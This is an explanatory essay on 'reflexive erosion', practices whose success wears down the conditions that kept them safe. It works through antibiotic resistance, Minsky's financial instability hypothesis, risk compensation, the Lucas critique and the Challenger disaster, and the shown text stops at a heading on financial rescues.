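# Practices whose own success erodes the conditions that made them safe

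## What does it mean for a practice to erode its own safety?

Reflexive erosion occurs when relying on a practice changes its surroundings in ways that make the practice less safe or less effective. The clearest example is antibiotic use, which favors resistant bacteria. Economists have described similar effects in finance, where long periods of stability encourage risky debt, and in accident prevention, where people who feel protected may take more risks. More recently, some writers have asked whether safety work on artificial intelligence could undermine itself in the same way.

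Penicillin cured infections because the bacteria that caused them could not survive it. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Alexander Fleming (1945) warned that this might not last. He said that microbes could easily be made resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to doses too weak to kill them, and that the same thing had occasionally happened in the body. He feared that anyone might one day be able to buy the drug in a shop and take too little of it. *The discovery of antibiotics*, a short history by ReAct, a network that campaigns against resistance, reprints the warning and adds that it soon came true. Fleming blamed underdosing, but a proper course also favours whichever bacteria can survive it, so even a cure can make the drug slightly less reliable for other patients.

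Debt may behave similarly, if the economist Hyman Minsky was right in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992). An economy is fairly robust when most borrowers can repay their debts out of income. Minsky held that over a long run of good years, the mix shifts towards borrowers who must keep refinancing, and that tighter credit can then force them to sell assets, which lowers asset prices. *Minsky Crisis*, a summary from the Levy Economics Institute, where he worked, applies the point to the rules and rescues that stabilise finance. Once these produce some stability, people change their behaviour until a speculative boom exceeds the limits those rules set. If rescues then soften the crash, they reward the people who took the risks.

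The third case is the car. A seat belt lowers the chance that a given crash kills the driver, but the number of crashes and the speed of the cars still depend on how people drive. Drivers who feel protected may speed up and lose part of the safety gain, which is called risk compensation, and some of the added risk may fall on pedestrians, who have no belt. The economist Sam Peltzman had earlier found that such responses cancelled virtually the whole benefit. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also found some response in time-series data, but the direct protection from the devices appeared to far outweigh it. Some response is therefore plausible, but it is harder to say whether it ever outweighs the protection.

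In all of these cases people rely on something that is safe only on certain terms, and their reliance alters the terms. More exactly, a practice undergoes reflexive erosion when:

1. it is safe only while some background condition holds;
2. relying on it weakens that condition;
3. the weakening shows up late, or somewhere other than in the user's own results.

The background condition for the antibiotic is bacteria that the drug can still kill. For the lender, it is borrowers with financial slack, and for the seat belt, it is drivers who are as careful as they would be without one.

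Without the requirement of delay or displacement, the definition would cover far too much. A kitchen knife cuts well only while it is sharp, and cutting blunts it, but the cook soon notices the dull edge and sharpens it. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic sees the patient get better, while the resistant strain may appear years later in another ward. The track record, meaning the practice's past outcomes taken as evidence about its future ones, can therefore keep looking good while the condition that made the practice safe erodes.

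### The pattern in symbols

Let h be the harm that comes from one use of the practice. Let x be the state of the background condition, scored so that zero is the condition at its best and higher numbers are worse. Let u be total use per period, by everyone. The simplest way to connect them is a pair of equations:

h = h₀ + b·x

dx/dt = a·u − r·x

Here h₀ is the harm per use while the background is intact, and b is the extra harm that each unit of deterioration brings. The rate at which the background gets worse is dx/dt. Each unit of use raises it by a, and recovery lowers it at the rate r, roughly the fraction of the damage that heals in each period once use stops. The straight lines are a simplification, because a real background may hold for a long time and then fail suddenly.

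If use stays steady, x climbs until healing keeps pace with damage, which happens at x = a·u/r. Harm per use then settles at h₀ + a·b·u/r. Multiplying by u gives the total harm in each period:

total harm = h₀·u + (a·b/r)·u²

Doubling the use doubles the first term and quadruples the second. The squared term also explains how sensible people can produce a bad result together. Somebody deciding whether to use the practice once more looks at h, the harm to expect from that use. But the extra use also makes x a little worse for everyone else, and at steady use this adds a further (a·b/r)·u of harm spread over all the others. No single doctor or bank has much reason to count it. (Drivers fit less neatly, since a driver's caution is mostly the driver's own. There the spillover runs through collisions with other people.)

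The equations also show how long the rise in harm takes to appear. If the background starts intact, x covers a share 1 − e^(−rt) of the distance to its final level after time t. If r is 0.1 per year, about a tenth of the eventual rise in harm appears after one year, and 63% after ten. A careful one-year trial would therefore measure harm close to h₀, and that figure would be accurate for that year. If r is zero, the background never recovers, and steady use makes it worse without limit.

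A practice can erode its own safety and still do enough good to be worth recommending. Suppose a safety device would cut the harm per trip from 10 units to 4 if everybody drove as before, but people drive faster, which adds 3 units back. The offset, the share of a safety gain that the responses to it cancel, is 3 out of 6, or 50%. The device is still worth having because it reduces the harm from 10 units to 7. The gain disappears at an offset of 100%, and the device does net harm only above that.

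### What it is easily confused with

A harbour chart loses accuracy as the sandbanks shift, and they would shift even if every ship stayed at home. Outside change has overtaken the practice of sailing by the chart. Here x gets worse but a is zero, so sailing less would not keep the chart accurate. To distinguish outside change from erosion, we can ask what would have happened to the background if nobody had relied on the practice. That is often hard to answer, since both can happen at the same time.

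Other practices were never safe, and luck hid this for a while. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the 1986 loss of the shuttle and its crew to the faulty design of a joint in the booster rockets. In a pressure test in 1977, before any shuttle had flown, the joint opened where the manufacturer had calculated that it would close. The joint had a high h₀ from the beginning, but a run of safe landings made it look low.

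Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the idea closest to reflexive erosion. It is the principle that a measure stops tracking its target once people have something to gain from the measure. Suppose a school pays its teachers according to test scores. The teachers drill the test, the scores climb, and the pupils read no better than before. The scores no longer show how well the pupils read, but the pupils need not be any worse off. In reflexive erosion, the harm rises whether or not anybody is measuring it. The two can happen together. If a regulator relies on one ratio to judge whether banks are sound, and banks learn to manipulate it, the ratio stops reflecting their soundness and the regulator's trust in it lets real risks build.

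### Earlier versions of the idea

The sociologist Robert Merton described a related pattern in a 1936 article on unanticipated consequences. Econlib, an online economics library, explains that his final case was the "self-defeating prediction", a public forecast that turns out false because people heard it and acted on it. Econlib's example is the warning that population growth would bring mass starvation, which helped spur the farming advances that have since made that famine unlikely. That forecast was gloomy and its failure was good news, whereas in reflexive erosion a reassuring forecast ("this is safe") leads people to behave in ways that make it less true. Merton's case also depends on people hearing the forecast, but bacteria, as Fleming's warning implies, can become resistant to a drug without one.

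Forty years later the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, gave the idea a mathematical form. He criticised the practice of estimating from past data how people behave and then using the estimates to predict the effects of a new policy. He argued that people make decisions to suit the conditions they face. A new policy changes those conditions, so people behave differently and the old estimates no longer apply. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, explains that governments cannot count on a statistical relationship to persist once they adopt a policy that aims to exploit it.

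Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In his model sellers see the price in their own market, but they cannot tell straight away whether it has risen because their goods are in demand or because all prices are rising. They hedge, and produce somewhat more. The rise in output above its normal path is then

θ·β·(actual inflation − expected inflation)

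where β is how readily sellers respond to a better price for their own goods and θ is how far they take a price rise to be such an improvement. While average inflation stays put, a statistician will find a dependable link between inflation and output. A government that tries to use the link by raising inflation for good will find that expected inflation rises just as much, and the bracket goes back to averaging zero. Erratic policy does damage too. Lucas has θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variation in relative prices between markets and σ² is the variation in the general price level around what sellers expect. If the two are equal, θ is one half. If policy triples σ², θ falls to one quarter, and the same surprise moves output half as much as it used to.

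Lucas's general formulation has the same loop as the x and u equations. The numbers that describe behaviour depend on the numbers that describe policy, much as h depends on the level of use but looks constant to anyone who has measured it at only one level. Lucas noted in a footnote that some of the drift in economic relationships comes from technology and not from people adapting to policy. His argument is broader than reflexive erosion, because adaptation can also work in a policy's favour, so knowing that people will respond is not enough to predict the direction of the effect. For example, he calculated that an investment tax credit that comes and goes frequently could move investment about seven times as much as one that firms believe to be permanent, because firms hurry to invest while it lasts.

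The management scholars Starbuck and Milliken (1988) applied the idea to a single organisation in *Challenger*, their account of the shuttle disaster. They argue that repeated success changed decision-makers' beliefs about the odds of further success. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflicted, kept adjusting the system based on experience. Starbuck and Milliken call this fine-tuning, and say it lowers the odds of success and continues until something serious breaks.

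A good deal in the official record supports them. According to the Presidential Commission, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rubber rings that sealed the joint. When tests and then flights showed damage to the rings, both responded by increasing the amount of damage they considered acceptable. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the same report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that the rules for the main engines had loosened in a similar way. At first NASA seems to have certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failing. Then cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The new limit for the blades was 1,375 seconds, without the factor of two. Later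 the argument was that only a complete fracture counted as a failure, not a crack, and by that standard no engine had ever failed. Feynman allowed that the cracks might be only a maintenance problem, but he objected that nobody knew this well enough to rely on it.

So the shuttle belongs under two headings, because the joint never worked as its designers intended, and the strictness that might have kept the shuttle on the ground weakened as flights kept returning safely. It is still a single accident, and people studied it because it ended badly. An organisation that trimmed its margins and stopped in time would have left no commission report, so the claim that fine-tuning continues until disaster is hard to test from cases like this one.

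At NASA, the people in charge of the practice were the ones who adapted. In the three main cases, someone or something else adapts. With antibiotics, the microbes adapt as strains that survive the drug become more common, whatever anyone believes about the drug. In finance, lenders and borrowers adapt by taking recent calm as a guide to how much debt is prudent. With safety devices, the users adapt, but they can respond only to protection they know about or believe in, so a driver who doesn't know about an extra airbag has no reason to go faster because of it.

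## How does antibiotic prescribing breed resistance, and can it be undone?

An antibiotic makes resistant bacteria more common by killing the bacteria that compete with them. Bacteria sometimes make errors when they copy their DNA to divide, so a few of the enormous number in an infected patient may happen to be protected from the drug. One may have an altered version of the molecule that the drug attaches to, while another pumps the drug out faster than it leaks in. These variants are usually rare because, without the drug, the difference doesn't help them and may even slow their growth a little. During treatment, the ordinary bacteria die or stop dividing, and the variants take over the food and space. Biologists call a condition that helps some variants survive more than others, such as the presence of an antibiotic, a selection pressure.

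Cižman and Plankar Srovin (2018) state in *Antibiotic consumption and resistance of gram-negative pathogens (collateral damage)* that a drug can select for a resistant strain wherever its concentration is high enough to stop the ordinary bacteria but too low to stop the resistant ones. For example, if 1 milligram per litre stops the ordinary strain and 16 milligrams per litre stops the resistant one, any part of the body where the level is between the two favours the resistant strain. Levels differ between tissues and fall between doses, so even during a course that cures the patient, the level will often be in that range somewhere in the body.

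An antibiotic also reaches bacteria that did not cause the illness. A pill for a bladder infection passes through the gut, where many species live harmlessly, and favors the resistant strains among them. The resistant bacteria remain after the patient recovers. They can spread to other people, and some can cause the next infection.

Bacteria can also acquire resistance from one another. Many resistance genes sit on plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can copy and pass on, so a harmless gut species can supply a resistance gene to a dangerous one. A single plasmid may carry genes against several drugs. Using any of those drugs then favours bacteria that carry the whole set, so resistance to a drug that doctors no longer prescribe can persist because they still prescribe a different one. A single mutation can sometimes cause resistance to several drugs too. Cižman and Plankar Srovin describe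 how fluoroquinolones, the family that includes ciprofloxacin, can select for bacteria with overactive drug pumps. In *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of hospital infections, this can produce resistance to practically every class of antibiotic in a single step.

Much antibiotic resistance follows from sensible treatment. A woman with a kidney infection may become dangerously ill without an antibiotic, so her doctor is right to prescribe one. The course also leaves her carrying a higher share of resistant bacteria for a while, and a few of them reach her family, her colleagues or the next patient on the ward. The added risk to each person is tiny, and nobody could trace it back to her prescription.

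Costelloe, Metcalfe and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of antibiotic prescribing in primary care on antimicrobial resistance*, observe that clinicians care first about the sick patient in front of them, so resistance in society at large may have little influence on whether they prescribe. But someone who has never taken an antibiotic can still catch an infection that resists it. Cižman and Plankar Srovin cite research suggesting that a person's risk of carrying resistant bacteria may depend more on how much antibiotic the whole population takes than on their own past use.

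Cižman and Plankar Srovin give an estimate that up to half of all antibiotic use is inappropriate. Cutting that use would reduce the selection pressure for resistance without harming patients, but appropriate use would still select for resistant bacteria.

### How fast resistance rises and falls

Let p be the share of a bacterial population that resists the drug. The odds of resistance are p/(1 − p), which is the number of resistant bacteria for each susceptible one. If the resistant bacteria multiply faster than the others by a rate s per year, the odds grow by a factor of eˢ each year, and their logarithm rises in a straight line:

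ln(p/(1 − p)) after t years = starting value + s·t

For an invented drug with an s of 0.7 a year, the odds of resistance double every year, because e to the power 0.7 is about 2. If 0.1% of the bacteria are resistant when doctors start using the drug, the logarithm of the odds starts at −6.9. It reaches zero, the point at which half the bacteria are resistant, after 6.9/0.7 years, or about ten. The resistant share is only about 3% after five years, but 12% after seven and 90% after thirteen. A hospital that reviewed the drug at five years would find that it still worked on 97 infections in 100, and would have little reason to worry.

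Now suppose that everyone stops using the drug when resistance reaches 50%. What happens next depends on the fitness cost, the disadvantage that a resistance gene brings its carrier when the drug is absent. A pump that runs all the time uses energy, for example. If the cost is 0.07 a year, the logarithm falls by 0.07 a year. Getting from 50% down to 10% means a fall of 2.2, which takes about 31 years, and a return to the original 0.1% would take about 99. With no fitness cost the share would simply stay at 50%. (In the earlier pair of equations the recovery rate was r. The fitness cost plays the same part here, and it can be zero.)

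Partial cuts may achieve even less. While the drug is in use, s is the advantage resistance gives its carrier minus its fitness cost, here 0.77 − 0.07. If the advantage is proportional to use, halving use lowers s to 0.385 − 0.07, or about 0.3, so resistance keeps rising, but more slowly. Doctors would have to cut use by about 91% just to hold resistance steady. If the fitness cost were larger, a much smaller cut would be enough.

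Epidemiologists have proposed a threshold of this sort for real drugs. According to Cižman and Plankar Srovin, observations in Finland and Iceland suggested that resistance takes hold once a population uses more than about 15 to 25 daily doses per 1,000 people per day, and that getting back below the threshold would require cutting use by at least half. If the model is right, no single figure could apply to every drug, because both the advantage and the disadvantage of resistance depend on the gene and the bacterium. But the model is crude. It ignores exchange with neighbouring populations, and in it the resistant share always moves towards 0% or 100%, while real resistance often levels off somewhere in between.

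### What a prescription does to the patient's own bacteria

Costelloe and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of people who had received antibiotics outside hospital. Five of the studies, with 14,348 participants, covered urinary tract bacteria and were good enough to combine. In the combined data, people treated within the past month had 4.40 times the odds of resistance of people who had not taken an antibiotic (95% confidence interval 3.78 to 5.12), and people treated within the past twelve months had 1.33 times the odds (1.15 to 1.53).

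A recent prescription roughly doubles the chance that the next urinary infection will resist the drug, a smaller increase than the one-month odds ratio of 4.40 might suggest. Among untreated people in the one-month comparison, the odds of resistance were 0.44, so about 31% had resistant bacteria. Multiplying those odds by 4.40 gives about 66%. Multiplying them by 1.33, the one-year ratio, gives about 37%, so most of the difference is gone when the window widens to a year.

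These figures may be unreliable. Most of the studies relied on past records. In many parts of the UK, doctors send a sample to the laboratory only after a first drug has failed, so people with both a recent prescription and a resistant infection are over-represented. Costelloe and colleagues also found some evidence that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. The twelve-month window includes people who had taken the drug only a few weeks earlier, so it is weak evidence of how long the effect lasts.

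One trial in the review avoids most of these problems. Researchers randomly assigned 224 healthy volunteers to take a placebo or one of two macrolides (the family that includes erythromycin), and tested the streptococci in their throats before and after. Compared with placebo, the odds of resistance were 12.2 times as high after one week, 6.1 times after one month, 3.6 times after two months and 2.2 times after six months. Because the volunteers were healthy and randomly assigned, failed treatment cannot explain the result. At least for these drugs and these bacteria, taking antibiotics causes resistance.

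How quickly does the effect fade? Bakhit, Hoffmann and colleagues (2018), in *Resistance decay in individuals after antibiotic exposure in primary care*, left out the backward-looking studies and combined 25 that had followed people forward in time. The answer depended on the drug and the bacterium:

- In *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a cause of pneumonia and ear infections, the odds of resistance were 4.2 times their earlier level a week after a penicillin and 1.7 times after a month.
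- After macrolides, the same bacterium showed no such decline. The odds ratio was 3.8 at one week and 5.2 at one month. At three months it was 8.1 in the studies with a control group, although a single study without one put it at 2.3, with a margin of error wide enough to include no effect.
- In *Haemophilus influenzae*, another bacterium of the nose and throat, one trial of penicillins found an odds ratio of 3.4 at one month and 1.0, meaning no difference, at three.

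Bakhit and colleagues could find little evidence beyond three months, and called for more.

Repeated treatment seems to increase the risk of resistance. In one study that Costelloe and colleagues reviewed, people who had taken three or more courses of amoxicillin in a year had about four times the odds of resistance compared with people who had taken one. The evidence on dose is conflicting. Costelloe and colleagues report that higher doses of amoxicillin were associated with more resistance in a study of 903 patients, whereas Cižman and Plankar Srovin, apparently describing the same study, report that higher doses were associated with less.

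The harm may persist even after a patient's own bacteria return to normal at three months, because the resistant strain may by then be growing in someone else. Costelloe and colleagues argue that even a temporary rise in resistance in one person could have a major effect on the level in the community, because bacteria constantly pass between people and others are also taking antibiotics.

### The effect on whole populations

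Populations that use more antibiotics generally have more resistance. Bell and colleagues (2014), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of antibiotic consumption*, collected 243 studies from outside hospitals, some of individuals and some of whole regions or countries. About two-thirds found that resistance rose with use, while the rest found no link or, occasionally, the opposite. The 88 studies that they could combine gave an odds ratio of 2.3.

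In European data that Cižman and Plankar Srovin cite, countries where 11 to 15% of serious *E. coli* infections resisted fluoroquinolones used 0.5 to 1.2 daily doses of those drugs per 1,000 people per day, while countries where 40 to 52% were resistant used 2.3 to 3.8. Some countries have a good deal of resistance despite using few antibiotics, however, so consumption within a country cannot be the whole explanation. Travel can bring in resistant bacteria, and crowding and poor sanitation help them spread. Part of what looks like erosion in one country may therefore come from prescribing in another, or from conditions that have little to do with prescribing.

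The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the most complete figures on current antibiotic resistance. Its *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) draws on more than 23 million confirmed infections, with 104 countries reporting for 2023. About one in six laboratory-confirmed infections that year was resistant. *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), a release from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, gives rates of one in three in South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean, one in five in Africa and one in seven in the Americas. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in more than 40% of the antibiotics WHO tracked, by an average of 5 to 15% a year. More than 40% of *E. coli* worldwide now resist third-generation cephalosporins, the first-choice drugs for the bloodstream infections they cause.

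WHO's headline figure was still that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections was resistant to antibiotics when it released *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) in November 2026. That figure is uncertain because nearly half of all countries reported nothing for 2023, and about half of those that did report lacked the systems to produce reliable data. Laboratories also test only the infections that doctors send them, which in many places will be the hard-to-treat ones. The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) reports WHO's estimate that resistance caused more than a million deaths in 2021 and was linked to several million more. These totals cover resistance from every source, so they do not measure how much of the harm comes from prescribing.

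### Recoveries and failures

If using a drug breeds resistance, stopping should reverse it, provided that resistance makes microbes less fit when the drug is absent. *Drug resistance reversal* (Pennings, 2026) collects cases in which people stopped using a drug or used less of it. Resistance here means the share of bacteria or parasites that are resistant. The table lists four cases in which resistance was reversed and two in which it was not. All the figures come from Pennings except the London percentages, which come from Cižman and Plankar Srovin.

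| Drug and place | Change in use | What happened to resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Chloroquine for malaria, southern Africa | Malawi stopped in 1993 and other countries followed | Clear reversal in Malawi within ten years; from nearly 100% to 0% in large parts of the region |
| Avoparcin in chickens, Denmark | Ban in 1995 | About 75%, then 40% and 20% in the next two years, and later between 0 and 5% |
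| Macrolides, Finland | From 2.4 to 1.4 daily doses per 1,000 people between 1991 and 1992 | From 19% in 1993 to 8.6% in 1996 |
| Quinolones, 16 European countries | Fewer prescriptions in 2021 than in 2011 | Fell in 15 of the 16 |
| Sulfonamides, UK | Down 98%, from around 3 million prescriptions in 1991 to 77,000 in 1999 | No fall; in London, a rise from 39.2% to 45.8% |
| Trimethoprim, one Swedish county | Down about 85% for two years | A slight fall, against a slight rise in a neighbouring county |

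Most of the recoveries were much faster than in the invented example, where the log-odds of resistance fell by 0.07 a year. In the Danish chickens they fell by about 1.5 in the first year and 1.0 in the second. In Finland they fell by about 0.3 a year, even though doctors were still prescribing more than half as much as before. If resistance was steady or rising before the Finnish cut, the model implies a fitness cost of at least 0.7 a year, ten times the invented one. The fastest recovery in Pennings's review involved piperaquine, another malaria drug. More than 80% of the parasites in Vietnam resisted it when doctors replaced it as the first choice, and a year and a half later almost none did.

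The Swedish result is less discouraging than it looks, because the experiment was too short to distinguish a small fitness cost from none. If the fitness cost was 0.07 and the county had stopped using trimethoprim altogether, resistance would have fallen only from 50% to between 46 and 47% in two years. England reduced its use of the drug over a longer period, from 2015 to 2023, and resistance fell there, though very slowly.

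That explanation fits the sulfonamides less well. Pennings reports that resistance was still high in 2004, five years after prescriptions had dropped to 77,000. She suggests that the resistance gene may not disadvantage the bacteria that carry it, that it may be on a plasmid with other useful genes, or that vets may have kept selecting for resistance by giving the drugs to animals. Nobody has established which of these explains it.

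Pennings found that quinolone use and resistance fell together in 15 countries and rose together in three. Sweden was the only country where they moved in opposite directions. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control and two other EU agencies examined much the same question in *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance in bacteria from humans and food‐producing animals* (2024). They found that 18 countries had significantly reduced their use of these drugs between 2014 and 2021, and that *E. coli* resistance fell significantly in seven of them. That share is far lower than Pennings's 15 out of 16 because the agencies counted only changes too large to put down to chance, while Pennings counted the direction of any change. The effect seems to be consistent across Europe but often too small to show up clearly in one country's data.

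Pennings's cases show that resistance can fall substantially, but not how likely that is for the next drug. She says she concentrated on successes because she thinks they have had too little attention, and that she lists only a few of the failures. She also warns of publication bias, since researchers may not publish, or even notice, a cut in antibiotic use that failed to reduce resistance.

### Why some drugs recover

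Pennings lists conditions that probably all hold when resistance falls after a cut in antibiotic prescribing. If resistance does not fall, the failure of any one of them could explain why.

For resistance to be undone, it has to carry a fitness cost, and that cost has to last. Bacteria sometimes acquire a second mutation that repairs the damage done by the first, so they stay resistant without the fitness cost. Biologists call this compensatory evolution. The longer a resistant strain circulates, the more chances it has to acquire such a mutation, which is a reason to act early.

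For resistance to decline, use of the drug must also actually stop. Resistance to sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, which replaced chloroquine in many places, did not widely reverse after countries gave it up as their standard malaria treatment. This resistance may barely reduce the parasite's fitness, but doctors also still use the combination for prevention. Chloroquine resistance remains very high in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, perhaps partly because people there still buy the drug informally. Resistant strains can also keep arriving from a neighbouring country or hospital faster than selection removes them.

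Finally, some susceptible bacteria must remain to take over, and the resistance gene must not be tied to something else that its carrier needs. In Malawi, the parasites that returned descended from susceptible ones that had survived. If a plasmid carries both the sulfonamide resistance gene and a gene for resistance to a drug that doctors still routinely prescribe, giving up sulfonamides won't make the first gene rarer.

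The fitness cost of resistance is the most important of these conditions and the hardest to use for prediction. Pennings infers that piperaquine resistance has a very high fitness cost for the parasite from how quickly it disappeared. This inference is reasonable, but it explains the recovery only after it has happened. To forecast a recovery, researchers would have to measure the fitness cost beforehand, under conditions close to those in a real patient, and then check whether compensatory evolution had already removed it.

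The type of bacterium may be a rough guide to whether resistance can be reversed. *Changes in resistance among coliform bacteraemia* (Hernandez-Santiago, Davey and colleagues, 2019) explains that resistance tends to be a greater disadvantage to gram-positive bacteria, such as streptococci, because of how their cell walls are built. The Finnish recovery fits this pattern because it was in streptococci, as do both failures in the table, which were in *E. coli*, a gram-negative bacterium. But the European quinolone data are also from *E. coli*, so the rule has exceptions.

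Resistance to quinolones falls across whole populations when doctors prescribe fewer of them, but it seems very stable within one person. Pennings describes an experiment in which 60 volunteers took a short course of the quinolone ciprofloxacin. Most of the resistant gut bacteria that had taken over showed no sign of declining after 70 days. She does not claim to know how to reconcile the two findings.

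Resistance can sometimes fall when patients take more of a drug. In the early 1990s nearly 20% of tuberculosis cases in New York City resisted several drugs, partly because patients interrupted a treatment that lasts for months. The city paid case workers to visit patients every day and watch them take their pills. This programme grew from fewer than 50 people in 1983 to more than 1,200 by 1994. The city also improved infection control in its hospitals and its main jail. Tuberculosis became less common, and a smaller share of cases were resistant. Many patients were taking more of their drugs than before, so this case fits Fleming's warning about taking too little. Infection control can also help. In US veterans' hospitals, better surveillance, isolation and handwashing accompanied a fall in the share of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resisted methicillin, from 57.7% in 2007 to 44.6% in 2019.

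### What ordinary cuts achieve

Few countries ban a drug that patients still need. Policies to persuade family doctors to prescribe less are more common, but their results are modest.

Hammond, Stuijfzand and colleagues (2020), in *Antimicrobial resistance associations with national primary care antibiotic stewardship policy*, followed general practices serving about 1.5 million people in South West England from 2013 to 2016. Total antibiotic use fell by 11%. Where a practice used less amoxicillin, ciprofloxacin or trimethoprim, its patients' *E. coli* were slightly less likely to resist that drug. Co-amoxiclav use fell by 49%, but where a practice used less co-amoxiclav or cefalexin, resistance to that drug was more likely. Hammond and colleagues thought unmeasured differences between practices might explain part of this, and called for randomised trials.

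The cuts in Tayside, in the east of Scotland, were far deeper. In 2009 the health service there set out to reduce use of four types of broad-spectrum antibiotic, which act against many kinds of bacteria. Its main reason was that these drugs encourage a dangerous gut infection. It trained family doctors, rewrote their guidelines, showed each practice how its prescribing compared with others and paid the average practice about £390 to take part. Three of the four types can treat infections with *E. coli* and its relatives. Three years later, doctors were prescribing each of those three 62 to 74% less than expected from earlier trends.

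Hernandez-Santiago and colleagues then studied 2,143 bloodstream infections with *E. coli* and related bacteria in people arriving at hospital between 2005 and 2015. Three and a half years after the programme began, resistance was 35% below the predicted level for fluoroquinolones and 48% below it for cephalosporins. For co-amoxiclav the gap was 18%, which could have been due to chance.

Those percentages make the result look better than it was, because they compare resistance with a rise that might have continued, not with its level before the programme. Resistance to fluoroquinolones was growing by 3.5 cases per 1,000 infections each quarter before the programme and shrank by about 0.9 each quarter afterwards. Growth in cephalosporin resistance slowed from 8.2 to about 1.2. The log-odds model predicts this kind of slow decline or near-standstill when a large cut brings use down to roughly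 the level where resistance helps bacteria as much as it harms them.

Even this much is uncertain. Tayside had no comparison region, because the rest of Scotland was changing its prescribing at about the same time. The local hospitals had also changed their own policy a few months earlier. A single straight line through all the years fitted the resistance data about as well as one with a break at the start of the programme. Hernandez-Santiago and colleagues concluded that very large cuts in prescribing bring more modest changes in resistance at best. They suggested that using new antibiotics carefully from the outset may do more good than trying to reverse established resistance, which is part of the case for keeping some drugs in reserve.

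## Does financial stability breed risk-taking?

The Levy Economics Institute summarizes Minsky's theory of debt as "Stability is destabilizing." In his theory, a run of good years leads lenders and borrowers to accept a thinner margin of safety, the amount by which a borrower's income or assets exceed what the borrower owes. Eventually the margin is so thin that an ordinary setback is enough to start a crisis.

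### Three kinds of borrower

Minsky starts with firms that borrow money now and promise to repay it from profits they have yet to earn. He sorts them by how well their income covers their payments:

- A hedge borrower earns enough to pay the interest and to repay the principal, the sum borrowed, as it falls due.
- A speculative borrower can pay the interest but has to replace maturing loans with new ones.
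- A Ponzi borrower cannot even cover the interest, and must borrow more or sell assets to pay it.

Ponzi borrowers are named after Charles Ponzi, a swindler who paid early investors with later investors' money, but they need not commit fraud. For example, a developer who borrows to pay the interest until the flats sell is a Ponzi borrower.

Suppose a brewery and an airline each earn 100 a year after running costs. The brewery owes 600 at 5% interest and repays 50 each year. Its payments come to 80, so it is a hedge borrower with 20 to spare. The airline owes 1,400 at 5%, and 60 of the principal falls due this year. It can pay the 70 of interest and put the remaining 30 towards the principal, but it has to borrow another 30 to repay the rest, so it is a speculative borrower. This causes no trouble while lenders are willing, and the airline's debt falls slightly.

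Then the interest rate on this debt rises to 8%. The brewery now pays 48 in interest and 50 in principal, which leaves it 2. The airline owes 112 in interest, more than its income, so it has become a Ponzi borrower without making any new decision. It must borrow 12 to cover the rest of the interest as well as 60 to replace the maturing loans, so its debt starts to grow.

Higher rates also reduce what the two firms are worth. Suppose investors value a firm at the sum that would yield 100 a year in interest. Each firm is then worth 2,000 at 5% but 1,250 at 8%. At the higher rate, the brewery is still worth 650 more than it owes, but the airline is worth 150 less than its debt. Lenders therefore have good reason to refuse the airline, and it will have to sell aircraft, probably while other airlines are selling theirs. Minsky expected this sequence when a central bank raises rates to fight inflation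 in an economy with many speculative borrowers. Forced sales lower the price of everyone's assets, including those of careful borrowers.

Minsky makes two general claims, which he calls theorems, though his 1992 paper doesn't formally prove either. The first is that an economy is stable under some mixes of borrowers and unstable under others. If hedge borrowers dominate, disturbances tend to die out. The economy becomes more likely to amplify disturbances as the share of speculative and Ponzi borrowers grows. The arithmetic of the brewery and the airline makes this easy to accept. The second claim, which does need evidence, is that prolonged prosperity moves an economy from the stable mix towards the unstable one. If that is true, a crisis can start without a war or a bad harvest.

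### Why good years thin the margin

A firm can become more fragile without taking on more debt. Tymoigne (2006), in *The Minskyan System, Part II*, explains that when most borrowers are safe, short-term loans are plentiful and cheaper than long-term ones. Suppose a brewery owes 600 in long-term debt and replaces it with one-year loans. It would save some interest, but the full 600 would fall due every year. The brewery would become a speculative borrower, able to pay interest from its income but forced to borrow again to repay the principal. Banks are always in this position because they lend for years using money that depositors can withdraw at any time.

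Nobody can calculate the right margin of safety, so lenders and firms follow convention. In Tymoigne's account, people avoid debt after a crash because they remember the harm it caused. As the memory fades, a few firms borrow more and prosper, and others copy them. During the boom, experts announce that the economy has entered a new era without crises.

Borrowing can also raise profits, which then seem to justify more borrowing. In Minsky's simple model of the economy, total profits equal total investment plus the government's deficit, because one firm's spending on machinery is another firm's revenue. Suppose firms plan to invest 300 and expect 200 of profit, so they arrange to borrow 100. If their combined investment lifts profits to 230, they need to borrow only 70. Their debts look safer than expected, and lenders conclude that they have been too strict. Tymoigne calls this the paradox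 of leverage. The extra profit came from the investment boom and would disappear with it, but no single firm or bank can see that from its own accounts.

As a result, debt burdens may not rise until late in an expansion. Lenders first become willing to accept heavier burdens. Debt payments start to outgrow profits later, as interest rates rise, loans get shorter and the government's deficit shrinks.

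Competition can thin the banking system's safety margin even if no bank becomes more willing to take risks. Suppose two banks start with 10 of capital each. The cautious bank holds assets worth 5 times its capital and the bold bank 10 times, and both earn 2% a year on their assets after paying their lenders. In good years the cautious bank's capital grows by 10% and the bold bank's by 20%. After ten such years they have about 26 and 62, and the bold bank holds 83% of their combined assets, up from 67%. Calm periods therefore select for bold banks, though one bad year could reverse the result by wiping out the bold bank and leaving the cautious one.

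Tymoigne insists that none of this is automatic. Business owners may stay conservative, loan officers may turn down weak projects, and private finances may not weaken if government spending leads the growth. These exceptions make the theory more believable but harder to test.

### How rescues reward risk-taking

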